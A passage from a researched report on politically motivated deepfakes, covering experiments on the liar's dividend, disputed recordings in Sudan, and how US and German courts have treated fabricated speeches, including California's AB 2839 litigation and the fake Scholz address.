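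Suppose an openly fake speech makes a viewer five percentage points more likely to doubt any clip, real or fake. If two of every 100 clips are fake, the viewer catches an extra 0.1 fakes and wrongly doubts an extra 4.9 real clips, or 49 real clips for each additional fake caught. If ten are fake, the viewer wrongly doubts nine real clips for each additional fake caught. Even then, the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if being fooled once is at least nine times as bad as wrongly doubting one real clip. That may be true of a forged evacuation order, but it is probably not true of an ordinary speech.

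Doubt about whether recordings are real hurts people whose only evidence is a recording and helps those the recording embarrasses. It doesn't hurt the makers of openly fake clips, who have already admitted that the clips aren't authentic.

### When politicians call real evidence fake

The liar's dividend is the benefit a politician gains by falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five preregistered experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. The politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the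 other blamed the politician's opponents.

When the scandal was reported in writing, both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician, by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations across the experiments. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and heard no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim. The false claims worked better than silence or an apology, and they swayed even some supporters of the other party. Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

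False claims that real videos were fake mostly failed to raise support for the politicians who made them. In February 2021, neither blaming opponents nor appealing to general uncertainty helped. In November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while appealing to uncertainty had no significant effect. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, which might explain the change. But the later experiment also came just after an election and drew on a different pool of participants, so the cause is unclear.

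These results are less reassuring about the present than about 2021. The researchers had expected denials to help politicians less against video than against text, because people would believe that video is harder to fake, but they had not expected denials to fail altogether. Advocates who release convincing, openly fake videos teach people that faking video is easy. There appears to be no replication with the generators of 2025 and 2026, and none of the five experiments tested audio, though many leaked conversations are audio recordings.

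The false claims did not reduce general trust in the media in any of the experiments that measured it. That is evidence against the broadest form of the worry, though trust had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of participants who saw none of these claims trusted the media.

### Genuine recordings under suspicion

Outside the laboratory, people have already dismissed authentic recordings as deepfakes. Ternovski and colleagues recount that supporters of Donald Trump suggested in January 2021 that his election concession video was a deepfake. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of faking footage of teenage cheerleaders based on an officer's "naked eye", but forensic experts found no sign of manipulation. In Gabon, according to Schiff and colleagues, the allegation that a video of a healthy-looking president was a deepfake helped spur an unsuccessful coup.

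Besides the fake recording of General al-Burhan, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* examines a case from Sudan's civil war in which a politician called a genuine recording fake. In July 2023, Mubarak Ardol claimed that his enemies had used AI to make a leaked recording of his conversation. He argued that recordings of his voice were publicly available and that anyone could now imitate even the dead. Investigators found that the leaked recording was authentic.

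Of the 105 comments examined, 91.4% rejected Ardol's claim that the recording was AI-generated and 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason for rejecting it was that the recording, with its overlapping voices and inside jokes, was too complex for AI to produce. This argument was reasonable in 2023 but is weak now that video generators produce synchronised dialogue. Other commenters demanded that Ardol stand by his words. The sample consists of the most-liked comments on X, so it overrepresents vocal people and popular opinions.

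A rumour about Hemedti, who leads the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, had a different outcome. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that he was dead and that footage of him alive was AI-generated. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour. Only 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. Prominent politicians backed the rumour and many people wished it were true, advantages that Ardol lacked.

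The contrast suggests that people seldom reject a recording only because it could be a deepfake, but that the possibility gives them a reason to reject one they already wanted to reject. If so, suspicion does the most harm when a recording tells a divided public something that one side dislikes. However, few countries have a media environment as damaged as Sudan's, so the 47.4% figure can't be used to predict how Belgians or Australians would respond.

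In March 2024, a member of the public in Sudan made a recording in which Hemedti appeared to plot with civilian politicians. It had been declared AI-generated, but people later shared it as authentic, and national television broadcast it.

### Could open fakes teach healthy caution?

Makers of open fakes can reply that undisclosed fakes will circulate anyway, and that it is better for people to learn about the technology from a labelled speech than from a forged one. Psychologists call this inoculation because, as with a vaccine, people encounter a weakened form of the deception before the real thing.

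Geissler and colleagues tested lessons that included written tips, a game and an explanation of how AI makes images, and the best of them improved detection without reducing trust in genuine images. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that text-based information and interactive games both helped people spot political deepfakes in video and audio. In the invented example, a lesson that raised the share of fakes the viewer doubted from 60% to 73%, and left the share of real clips doubted at 20%, would catch 1.3 more fakes in a feed with ten.

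An advocate's video teaches much less than the training by Geissler's team, which pointed people to a few visible flaws in plain language or let them practise and corrected their mistakes. A fake prime minister who talks about the climate and then admits to being synthetic gives viewers no practice and no method for spotting fakes. They learn only that such fakes exist, which is all that Americans were told in the warning that made them doubt Romney. Even purpose-built lessons can backfire. Geissler and colleagues cite earlier training that made people doubt real images more, and the Sudan study cites similar criticism of inoculation games.

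Caution can still be useful if it leads people to check clips rather than dismiss them. Vaccari and Chadwick distinguished scepticism, which leads people to question where a clip came from, from cynicism, which leads them to give up on finding out. Pocock's viewers could check whether either party had announced a ban on gambling advertising, and the maker of such a video could point them to that check. The check would remain useful even when newer fakes no longer have visible flaws.

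### Are there enough of these videos to matter?

Even so, advocates may make too few videos to change what the public believes about recordings. BuzzFeed's Obama video drew about five million views each on YouTube and Facebook, yet 96% of the British participants had not seen it. The Wilmès video reached less than 1% of Belgians. The news media spread far more suspicion. A rough search by Ternovski and colleagues in March 2021 found 11,700 articles about deepfakes on five popular American news sites, and 62.5% of them used words such as "threat" or "danger".

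One more openly fake speech adds almost nothing to the general level of doubt. Videos meant to prove how easily anyone can fake a politician probably add the most, because reporters repeat that message to people who never saw the videos.

The objection is weaker for the politician whom the video depicts. One famous, convincing fake of a leader's own voice would help them disown a genuine recording far more than the worldwide number of deepfakes would. Ardol had to argue from what the technology could do in general, and almost nobody accepted the argument. A prime minister whose face and voice activists had already faked could point to an example that the public remembered. No experiment has tested this, but one video would be enough, and the activists who made it would often have the most to lose if the leader later disowned a real promise.

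## When does United States law protect a fabricated speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, limits both legislators' power to ban videos like these and politicians' ability to sue over them. It applies to private lawsuits because a court uses the power of the state when it orders a speaker to pay damages. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on a political deepfake, so lower courts have relied on older cases about a newspaper advertisement, a magazine parody and a man who lied about receiving a medal.

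### The older decisions

In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that got some details of police conduct wrong. The Court held that a public official cannot win damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The rule protects honest mistakes but does much less for the maker of a deepfake, who knows that the politician never said the words.

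Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988) concerned a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A small-print notice at the bottom said not to take it seriously. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because it found that nobody could reasonably take the ad as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. Under the ruling, a public figure who sues over a parody must show that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice, even if the parody is cruel.

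Neither case settled whether the government may punish a lie simply because it is a lie. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a law against such claims. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Four of the six rejected any general free-speech exception for falsehoods, and the other two voted to strike down the law on narrower grounds. All six accepted that the law may punish lies that do a recognised kind of harm, such as fraud, defamation or impersonating a government officer.

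Novak v. City of Parma concerned a parody that carried no disclaimer. In 2016 Anthony Novak set up a Facebook page with the name and profile picture of the police department in Parma, Ohio, and posted invented notices, including a job advertisement that discouraged minorities from applying. He deleted comments that called the page fake, and when the department warned the public about the page, he copied the warning onto it. Police arrested him, and he spent four days in jail. After a jury acquitted him of disrupting police work, he sued. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held in 2019 that a parody needs no disclaimer if a reasonable reader would recognize it as parody, even if a few readers are confused. In 2022 the court nevertheless ended his suit, ruling that the officers were immune because no settled law established that deleting the comments and copying the warning were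 protected speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Novak's case matters to advocates who rely on viewers to work out the joke. He won on the principle but received no compensation, largely because of what he did to maintain the illusion.

### The Kamala Harris video and California's law

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted one on 26 July 2024 titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". It played a synthetic version of Harris's voice over her campaign footage, so that she appeared to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted it the same day without the word "parody", and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom of California wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal.

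On 17 September Newsom signed two bills on the subject, and Kohls sued that day. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, another online humorist, later joined him. The first bill, AB 2839, was aimed at people who make or share deepfakes. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) sets out how it worked:

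- Content was "materially deceptive" if someone had digitally created or modified it so that it would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record.
- Nobody could knowingly and with malice distribute such content showing a candidate saying or doing something they had not, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects.
- Similar rules covered elected officials, election officials and voting equipment, where the content was reasonably likely to undermine confidence in the result.
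- The ban began 120 days before an election and, except for depictions of candidates, lasted until 60 days after it.
- Anyone who received the content could sue for damages.

Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried a disclaimer throughout the video, in type at least as large as any other text on screen. An earlier draft had exempted satire without that condition, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

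AB 2839 would not have covered most of the advocacy videos in this report. If a Californian group had fabricated a video of a governor giving the speech that Extinction Rebellion wrote for Sophie Wilmès, the law would have applied only if the governor was a candidate and the speech was likely to hurt them, or if the speech cast doubt on the outcome of an election. But a group could not be sure in advance whether the law applied, since the same speech may help a politician with some voters and hurt them with others.

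### Why the law failed

Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, while the case continued, and ruled against it for good on 29 August 2025. He found that it treated speech differently according to its subject, viewpoint and speaker (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, 2025). The law targeted speech about elections, and it punished fabrications that harmed a candidate but not those that helped one. It also let candidates post deepfakes of themselves and broadcasters air deceptive content if they included a disclaimer, while other people faced a ban.

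A law that singles out speech in this way must pass strict scrutiny. The state must show a compelling interest and prove that it chose the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that the state's interest was compelling. He cited the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden urged people not to vote, and research indicating that deepfakes can influence voters and weaken their trust in elections.

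California lost because Mendez found that the state had less restrictive ways to pursue its goal. Defamation, privacy and copyright law already gave injured politicians a remedy. The state could also have limited the ban to lies about when, where and how to vote, let only candidates who were actually harmed sue, or relied on fact-checking and public education. The state's expert had testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for correction. Mendez gave more weight to the challengers' expert, who pointed to Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, and the chatbot Grok, both products of Musk's companies.

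The experiments on warnings described earlier give some support to California's expert, but they do not establish that a ban would work better than a correction, which the state must prove under strict scrutiny.

The disclaimer requirement failed for a separate reason. The government generally may not force people to say things, and the required text would have filled the frame of Kohls's video. Mendez concluded that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". This limit can make effective labels hard to require, since viewers often miss small type and a label they cannot miss may leave no room for the video.

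In 2024 Mendez suggested that a narrower labelling rule might survive, and he left in place the rule for audio, which required a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and every two minutes in between. In 2025 the District Court struck down the audio rule too, because it bound only candidates who portrayed themselves. Smaller type would not have saved the satire label either, because without the ban the law would have required a notice on jokes but not on fakes meant to deceive. That reasoning leaves open a modest label for all deceptive deepfakes, though Mendez held that any law compelling non-commercial speech, even a plain statement of fact, must pass strict scrutiny.

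He also found the law too vague. He gave the example of an AI video that falsely shows a candidate calling for open borders and an amnesty, which might please the candidate's base and repel everyone else. Nobody could tell beforehand whether the video would harm the candidate, and therefore whether it was legal.

### The case for California

California had a stronger argument than the result suggests. AB 2839's definition covered only content that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, which is close to the line the Supreme Court drew in Hustler. On that reading, a parody that nobody could believe needs no exemption because the law does not cover it. The state also argued that the statute required malice, a term from libel law, and so punished only knowing falsehoods that do harm, as Alvarez allows. It compared the disclaimer to the notices that identify who paid for a campaign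 ad, which courts judge by a more lenient test.

The first argument failed because the state did not maintain its position on the Harris video. In 2024 it had argued that a voter could have taken the video for real, but at the August 2025 hearing its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered it. Mendez reasoned that if the state could not classify the video that had prompted the law, nobody else could be expected to classify their own videos.

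Other parts of his reasoning are more open to dispute. The 2024 order cites Sullivan to argue that even deliberate lies about the government are protected. That is true of the government as an institution, but an individual official can still sue over a deliberate lie. The 2025 judgment ends by quoting Garrison v. Louisiana (1964) on the value of speech about public affairs, but in that same decision the Supreme Court held that a knowingly false statement is not constitutionally protected. Alvarez later narrowed that remark to settings such as defamation. Even so, the precedents leave more room to punish deliberate fabrication than the two rulings suggest. The First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh made a similar observation, telling The Washington Times (2024) that the judge seemed "very skeptical" of restricting even knowing falsehoods in campaigns.

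The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, worked with Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic on a brief supporting the state. The group compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and taking someone's likeness, but conceded that the statute "sweeps more broadly". Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, also filed in support of the state.

Cass Sunstein argued in *Falsehoods and the First Amendment* (2020) that the government should be able to act against deepfakes that are not disclosed as such, even when they are not defamatory. Richard Hasen, an election law scholar, has proposed requiring an "altered" label on synthetic media instead of banning it. Both proposals rest on the idea that a recording serves as evidence. Readers can weigh a columnist's claim that the governor secretly favours a carbon tax, whereas a video of the governor announcing the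 tax seems to settle the matter. A broad labelling rule would also avoid the unfairness that Mendez saw in labelling only jokes.

The main objection is about who enforces the rule. Justices on both sides in Alvarez warned against letting the state decide what is true in politics, and AB 2839 let almost any viewer sue. A rule that required labels on realistic fakes and was enforced by a neutral body would be much easier to defend, but California did not write one.

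### The platform law and the appeal

The second bill, AB 2655, required platforms with at least a million users in California to remove or label deceptive election content and respond to users' reports within 36 hours. X and the video site Rumble challenged it alongside Kohls and the Babylon Bee.

Mendez struck it down at the hearing on 5 August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Federal law overrides state law. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* quotes a Politico reporter who noted that the judge declined to rule on the free speech arguments against the state law. A written order followed on 20 August.

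California appealed in September 2025, and the case is now before the Ninth Circuit (No. 25-6138). According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), the state contends that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because it gives them no discretion over what to remove and only requires them to follow the law. X replies that Section 230 forbids taking that discretion away, and that any statute could avoid Section 230 if "follow the law" were a separate duty. The other challengers add a constitutional argument. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* quotes their complaint that California never proved the targeted content had deceived "a single voter".

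The parties finished their main briefs in March 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. The dispute is over AB 2655, so a ruling may do little to clarify the law for people who make deepfakes. Section 230 protects the platform but not the person who made the video.

### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Federal judges in two other states have since followed Mendez's approach, while in Minnesota the challengers never reached the free speech question.

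| Law | Decision | Reason | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Struck down, August 2025 | Content, viewpoint and speaker discrimination; vagueness | State may not enforce it against Kohls, the Babylon Bee or Rickert |
| California, AB 2655 | Struck down, August 2025 | Section 230 | Under appeal |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Struck down, January 2026 | Content and speaker discrimination | Ban on deceptive election media fails |
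| Montana, SB 25 | Blocked for now, September 2026 | Content and viewpoint discrimination | State may not enforce it against one committee and its treasurer |
| Minnesota, challenge by Kohls and a legislator | Injunction refused, January 2025 | His labelled parody fell outside the law; she had waited too long | Law left in force |
| Minnesota, challenge by X | Dismissed for lack of standing, December 2025 | X did not show that it spread deepfakes knowingly and with the intent the law requires | Law left in force |

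Hawaii's law covered media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote, according to The Washington Times (2026). The second category could include flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. A legislature might copy that wording to avoid favouring one viewpoint, but its law would then also apply to advocates who make a leader look good. Hawaii's law failed even with that wording, because it singled out election speech and treated speakers differently.

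The Montana case comes closest to advocacy. Accountability in State Government, a political committee run by the former legislator Dan Bartel, sent out mailers that used AI images to criticise legislators' voting records. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes some that showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins to symbolise bills they had supported. Three candidates complained, but the day before the hearing, the state's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and promised to dismiss the complaints. The judge went ahead anyway and found the law too broad for its purpose, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. She limited her order to the committee and Bartel, citing a 2025 Supreme Court decision against injunctions that protect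 people who are not parties to a case.

In California, an advocate who was not a plaintiff cannot rely on the injunction against AB 2839. The injunction binds state officials, but the law also let private viewers sue. Other judges would probably find Mendez's reasoning persuasive, but a federal trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

Minnesota's law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Kohls failed to win an injunction against it because a video plainly labelled as parody would not deceive a reasonable person and so was not a deepfake under the statute. In California, a similar label had not exempted his work from the state's law. Goldman (2025), in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, quotes the court's finding that X was "agnostic" about why its users posted deepfakes. An advocate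 who wants a policy but does not care who wins the election could make a similar argument about intent.

### When the speech is sincere

The challengers in these cases were humorists and a committee whose mailers the regulator called satire. Extinction Rebellion's speech for Wilmès was serious and looked real. No American court appears to have ruled on a video of that kind. The closest dispute did not involve AI. In October 2009 the Yes Men, a pair of activist pranksters, held a press conference in the name of the US Chamber of Commerce and announced that the business lobby had dropped its opposition to climate legislation. Some news outlets reported the announcement as true. The Chamber sued, making trademark and other claims, then withdrew the suit in 2013 before the court ruled on the merits.

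The creator of a realistic fabricated speech without a disclosure cannot use the defence that succeeded in Hustler, because a reasonable viewer might well take the speech as fact. That does not make the speech illegal, because under Alvarez someone still has to identify a recognised harm. A clear disclosure gives stronger protection, since a viewer who knows that the leader never gave the speech has not been told anything false about what the leader said.

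#### Defamation and false light

To win a libel suit, the politician would have to prove that the video made a false statement of fact about them, that it damaged their reputation and that the maker acted with actual malice. An invented quotation can meet the first condition. In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations that he said a journalist had made up, and the Supreme Court held that altering a speaker's words can support a libel claim if it materially changes their meaning. A libel claim over the Schumer video, which used his real words and invented the grin, would therefore be weak.

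Most advocacy videos would not be defamatory because they would not damage the politician's reputation. Courts seldom regard an ordinary policy opinion as disgraceful, so a governor who falsely appears to support a citizens' assembly has probably not been defamed, even if the lie loses her votes. But she would have a strong claim if a realistic, unlabelled video showed her admitting that she had hidden a report on flood risk, and the maker's good cause would be no defence.

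Actual malice seems easy to prove against someone who made up the speech, but a disclosure can make it harder. In New Times v. Isaacks (2004), a Texas newspaper had published a satirical story, with invented quotations, about a real judge jailing a six-year-old over a book report, and some readers believed it. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper. It asked whether the publisher knew, or recklessly ignored, that reasonable readers would take the story as fact. Under that test, a prominent label is good evidence that an advocate did not act with actual malice. Kenneth Lurt would have weaker evidence, because he left only "breadcrumbs" in his Jill Biden video.

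Some states also recognise a claim called false light, for falsehoods that a reasonable person would find highly offensive even if they do not damage a reputation. This claim might suit Jill Biden better than defamation, since the fake made her appear to turn publicly on her husband. Related claims can succeed even when the portrayal is flattering. In the 1960s the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn used a New York privacy statute, which restricts the use of a person's name and picture, to win a case over an admiring children's biography full of made-up dialogue. A court might hesitate to extend that ruling to invented statements of a politician's views on public policy, where constitutional protection is strongest.

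#### Right of publicity

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. The singer Bette Midler used a similar claim against Ford in 1988 over an advertisement that used a soundalike. A voice clone in an advertisement could plainly infringe the right too.

Most right-of-publicity claims against advocacy groups fail because the groups usually aren't selling anything. California's publicity statute also exempts uses in connection with news, public affairs or a political campaign. The legal risk is greater if a group puts the AI-generated politician on merchandise or in an advertisement for a paid service. A fundraising video falls between these cases, and the outcome would depend on the state.

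People who alter broadcast footage may also face a copyright claim from whoever owns the footage, which is usually not the politician. Footage that federal employees shoot as part of their work has no copyright in the United States.

#### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud requires a knowing lie, someone who relies on it, and a resulting loss. AB 2839 required neither reliance nor loss, which was one reason Mendez refused to treat it as a fraud law. A voter who changes her mind about carbon taxes after watching a fake speech has lost nothing that a court can measure, and the same is probably true of someone who signs a petition. But if a group shows a senator appearing to endorse its work and asks for money, people who gave because of the endorsement could have a good claim, and state authorities could act as well. The Supreme Court held in Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates (2003) that the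 First Amendment does not protect fundraisers who deliberately mislead donors. Issue groups are more likely to expose themselves to this claim by accident than to any other discussed here, because petition pages often lead to a donation form.

The federal impersonation offence applies only to someone who pretends to be a federal officer and either acts as one or uses the pretence to obtain something of value. A group that posts a deepfake of a cabinet secretary under its own name depicts an official without claiming to be one. The legal risk rises if the group opens an account in the secretary's name, or uses a cloned voice to phone a government office and give instructions. The plurality in Alvarez defended laws of this type because they protect the workings of government, a narrower aim than keeping politics truthful. California also prohibits credibly impersonating a real person online,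 but only for a purpose such as harming or defrauding someone.

Even a clear deception can be hard to prosecute. Steven Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, admitted his role, but a state jury acquitted him in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million because the calls displayed a false caller ID.

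## How have German courts judged fabricated speeches made as political art?

A Berlin court has judged a realistic, serious video speech that activists wrote for a sitting head of government, a kind of video that no American court appears to have considered. On 27 November 2023 the Centre for Political Beauty, a Berlin art collective, released a fake "speech to the nation" by Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In it he seemed to announce that his government would seek a ban on the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The collective wanted that ban. Only the federal government and the two chambers of parliament can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party, so Scholz's government could have taken the step announced in the video.

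### The speech and its two versions

According to Friedrichs's school worksheet *Wenn der Schein trügt*, the collective took footage of a genuine 2022 address, replaced the sound with an AI-generated voice and opened the video with a convincing copy of the Chancellery's logo. The fake chancellor warns of efforts to overturn the constitutional order and says he will no longer tolerate them. He asks the public to collect evidence against the AfD and submit it through a website. According to The Decoder's *Deepfake activism*, he also sets a date for the move, the fifth anniversary of the death of Walter Lübcke, a conservative politician whom a right-wing extremist shot in 2019.

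Winters's *The AfD Ban by Center for Political Beauty* describes the larger campaign that included the video. The collective built a mock prison outside the Chancellery with AI-made mugshots of AfD politicians. It also wrote to AfD members in their party's name, asking for material that opponents could use in a ban procedure. By its own count, the website gathered more than 2,000 pieces of evidence about some 350 people. The site also contained jokes, such as a message from the finance minister regretting that he had found no money for it in the federal budget.

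The call for evidence made this speech riskier than the Belgian and Dutch climate videos. The Wilmès video could mislead viewers about government policy, but people who believed the Scholz speech might have sent an art collective private messages from a colleague or relative, thinking they were sending them to the state.

A government spokesperson wrote that such deepfakes "are no fun" and stir up uncertainty and manipulate people. The collective deleted the video at the government's request, but then uploaded a new version. According to Engleitner (2024), *Berlin District Court grants injunction against distribution of deepfake video of Chancellor*, the first version showed the federal eagle behind Scholz. The second left out the eagle, opened with the words "Politische Schönheit Originals" (Political Beauty Originals) and had background music. Only viewers who knew the collective would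 have taken those words as a warning. Engleitner mentions no notice in either version that Scholz had never given the speech.

### The government's right to its name

The government demanded that the collective delete the second version too. When the collective refused, the government, not Scholz personally, asked the court for an urgent injunction under section 12 of the German Civil Code, which protects the right to a name and applies to public authorities as well as people. A claimant must show that someone used the name without permission, confused people about who was behind the use, and harmed an interest worth protecting. The claimant can then demand that the other side stop, by analogy with section 1004, a rule about property.

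On 13 February 2024 the Berlin Regional Court II granted the injunction. The judges did not decide whether the videos were art, because they thought the government's right to its name would prevail either way. They held that viewers must be able to recognise satire as satire. In the first version, the close imitation of Scholz's voice and manner of speaking, together with the eagle, suggested a genuine public address. In the second, the collective's name, the music and the badly synchronised lips did not remove that impression. The judges stressed that criticising political parties remained lawful, but they were concerned that fake news could undermine trust in the government's communications and in news reporting generally.

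The research described earlier supports the judges more strongly on recognisability than on trust. In the American experiment with Nancy Pelosi, viewers complained of artificial-looking footage far more often when her words were out of character. A solemn warning about extremism is in character for a German chancellor, so many viewers would probably have overlooked the lip movements, although nobody surveyed people who saw this video. The evidence that one fake speech reduces trust in genuine ones is much weaker.

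The injunction is provisional, and a full trial could end differently because courts decide urgent applications quickly and on limited evidence. The collective announced that it would appeal, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (2026), a report that the German parliament's technology assessment office last updated in August 2025. No appeal ruling appears to have been published since. The collective took the video off its own website, and Winters dates the ban there to 19 February 2024.

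The letters to AfD members led to a separate criminal case against the collective's founder, Philipp Ruch. He was acquitted in January 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2026), a news site hostile to the collective. The verdict has no bearing on the video because the injunction did not depend on a crime.

### Did the court undervalue artistic freedom?

A spokesperson for the collective accused the government of pettily censoring a work of art when it should have been dealing with the AfD. This complaint has some force under German constitutional law. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows ordinary statutes to limit freedom of opinion but has no such clause for art, so only another constitutional value can limit artistic freedom. Judges who have not decided whether a video is art can hardly say how much its artistic side should count. The government's interest was also unusual, because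 a state cannot normally invoke fundamental rights against its critics and the case concerned a government's name rather than a person's dignity.

Some writers found the fake easy to spot. Winters thought the lips quickly gave it away, though she found the voice and manner authentic. Reinhardt (2023), in *Der falsche Scholzomat*, also considered the fake obvious and pointed to a joke about donations at the end, but he dismissed the action as self-promotion. Both already knew the campaign was the collective's work, so their reactions are poor evidence of how someone who came across the clip in a feed would judge it.

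A broader objection is that a rule requiring every viewer to be able to see through the fiction from the start would make work like this collective's impossible, because pretence is its artistic method. Before the 2021 federal election, the collective posed as a delivery company and took in five million AfD flyers that it never delivered. *Grundrechtsschutz für politische Aktionskunst* (Fischer-Lescano and Hanschmann, 2022), a legal opinion on that action and on the constitutional protection of political action art, quotes the collective's aim of showing civil society what a democracy that defends itself can do.

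*Wie viel Unwahrheit verträgt die Kunst?* (2023), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, reached the opposite conclusion two months before the ruling. It argued that a ban on distributing the video would probably be a proportionate interference with the collective's artistic freedom. Under German law, an interference is proportionate if it serves a legitimate aim, helps achieve it, goes no further than necessary and does no more harm than good.

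The facts fit that argument fairly well. The injunction let the collective keep its mock prison, its website and its demand for a ban on the AfD, and barred only a speech that people could mistake for an official announcement. The argument is weakest on necessity, because an order to keep a plain notice on screen would have interfered less. Since the ruling depends on viewers' confusion, a version with such a notice should be lawful. Engleitner's summary doesn't indicate what notice the judges would have accepted, so other artists can't tell from it what would be enough.

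### Art and satire that the courts did recognise

In an earlier case against the same collective, judges accepted that an action was art but still restricted it. In 2017 the collective built a replica of Berlin's Holocaust memorial beside the home of the AfD politician Björn Höcke, who had called the original a "monument of shame", and claimed to have him under surveillance. Zentrum für Politische Schönheit's *Die Freiheit der Kunst gegen die Freiheit der Justiz*, the collective's own account of its legal disputes, summarises the Cologne Regional Court's judgment of March 2018. The court held that artistic freedom covered the whole action, including the surveillance, whether it was real or staged. It then weighed that freedom against Höcke's privacy. It banned footage of him inside his house but allowed aerial pictures of the building, because they showed how close the memorial stood. If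 the Berlin judges had reasoned in the same way, they might still have banned the Scholz video, but they would have had to explain why protecting the government's name outweighed the collective's artistic freedom.

Recognisable satire can also defeat a claim based on the right to one's name. After the television satirist Jan Böhmermann attacked a Saxon beekeeper's business on his show, the beekeeper responded by advertising honey with Böhmermann's picture and name. Böhmermann sued and lost. The higher regional court in Dresden accepted that the advertisement interfered with his rights, according to its press release on Medienservice Sachsen, but found that the beekeeper was recognisably engaging in satire and defending himself against the show's accusations. The beekeeper's freedom of expression therefore outweighed Böhmermann's right to his name, even though the beekeeper was also selling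 honey.

In 2005, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a business magazine's photomontage that placed the head of Ron Sommer, a former chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body and showed him sitting on a crumbling company logo. Readers could see that the scene was a joke, but not that the magazine had also stretched his face slightly. The court held that a photograph implies that the person really looks that way, and that freedom of expression does not protect such an implication when it is false, even in satire. An advocate who puts a prime minister in an absurd setting could therefore still be liable for false details that viewers take as authentic.

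### The right to one's own words and voice

If the collective had used an opposition leader, section 12 might have been less useful, because viewers would not have connected the speech with the state. The politician could have relied on the general right of personality, which German courts derive from the Basic Law. According to the Deutscher Bundestag report, this right protects people from having words attributed to them that they never said, even if the words are neither dishonourable nor private. The Federal Constitutional Court recognised this protection in 1980. In another decision that day, it ruled for the novelist Heinrich Böll, whom a television commentator had misquoted while accusing him of encouraging terrorism. The court held that freedom of opinion does not cover incorrect quotations.

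This right could apply even to a flattering speech like the one attributed to Wilmès. Judges must balance it against freedom of communication, considering whether the material concerns a public figure and contributes to a debate of general interest. But false statements of fact usually carry little weight in that balance, and the maker of a deepfake knows that the quotation is false.

German law also generally forbids publishing a person's picture without consent, except for pictures of contemporary events. The Federal Constitutional Court normally recognises the public's interest in such pictures only if they are unaltered. Since 2021, copyright law has allowed parody without the copyright owner's permission, provided that viewers can recognise it as an adaptation. An advocate who lip-syncs a broadcast without permission therefore has to make the alteration recognisable under copyright law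 as well.

In August 2025 the Berlin Regional Court II applied the right of personality to a voice clone in a case brought by Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis. A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers and an online shop had used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice to narrate two videos. According to The IPKat (2025), a blog on intellectual property law, the YouTuber argued that he had bought the AI voice and could use it, particularly for satire. The court rejected this argument and awarded Lehmann €2,000 for each video. According to the parliamentary report, the judgment was not yet final.

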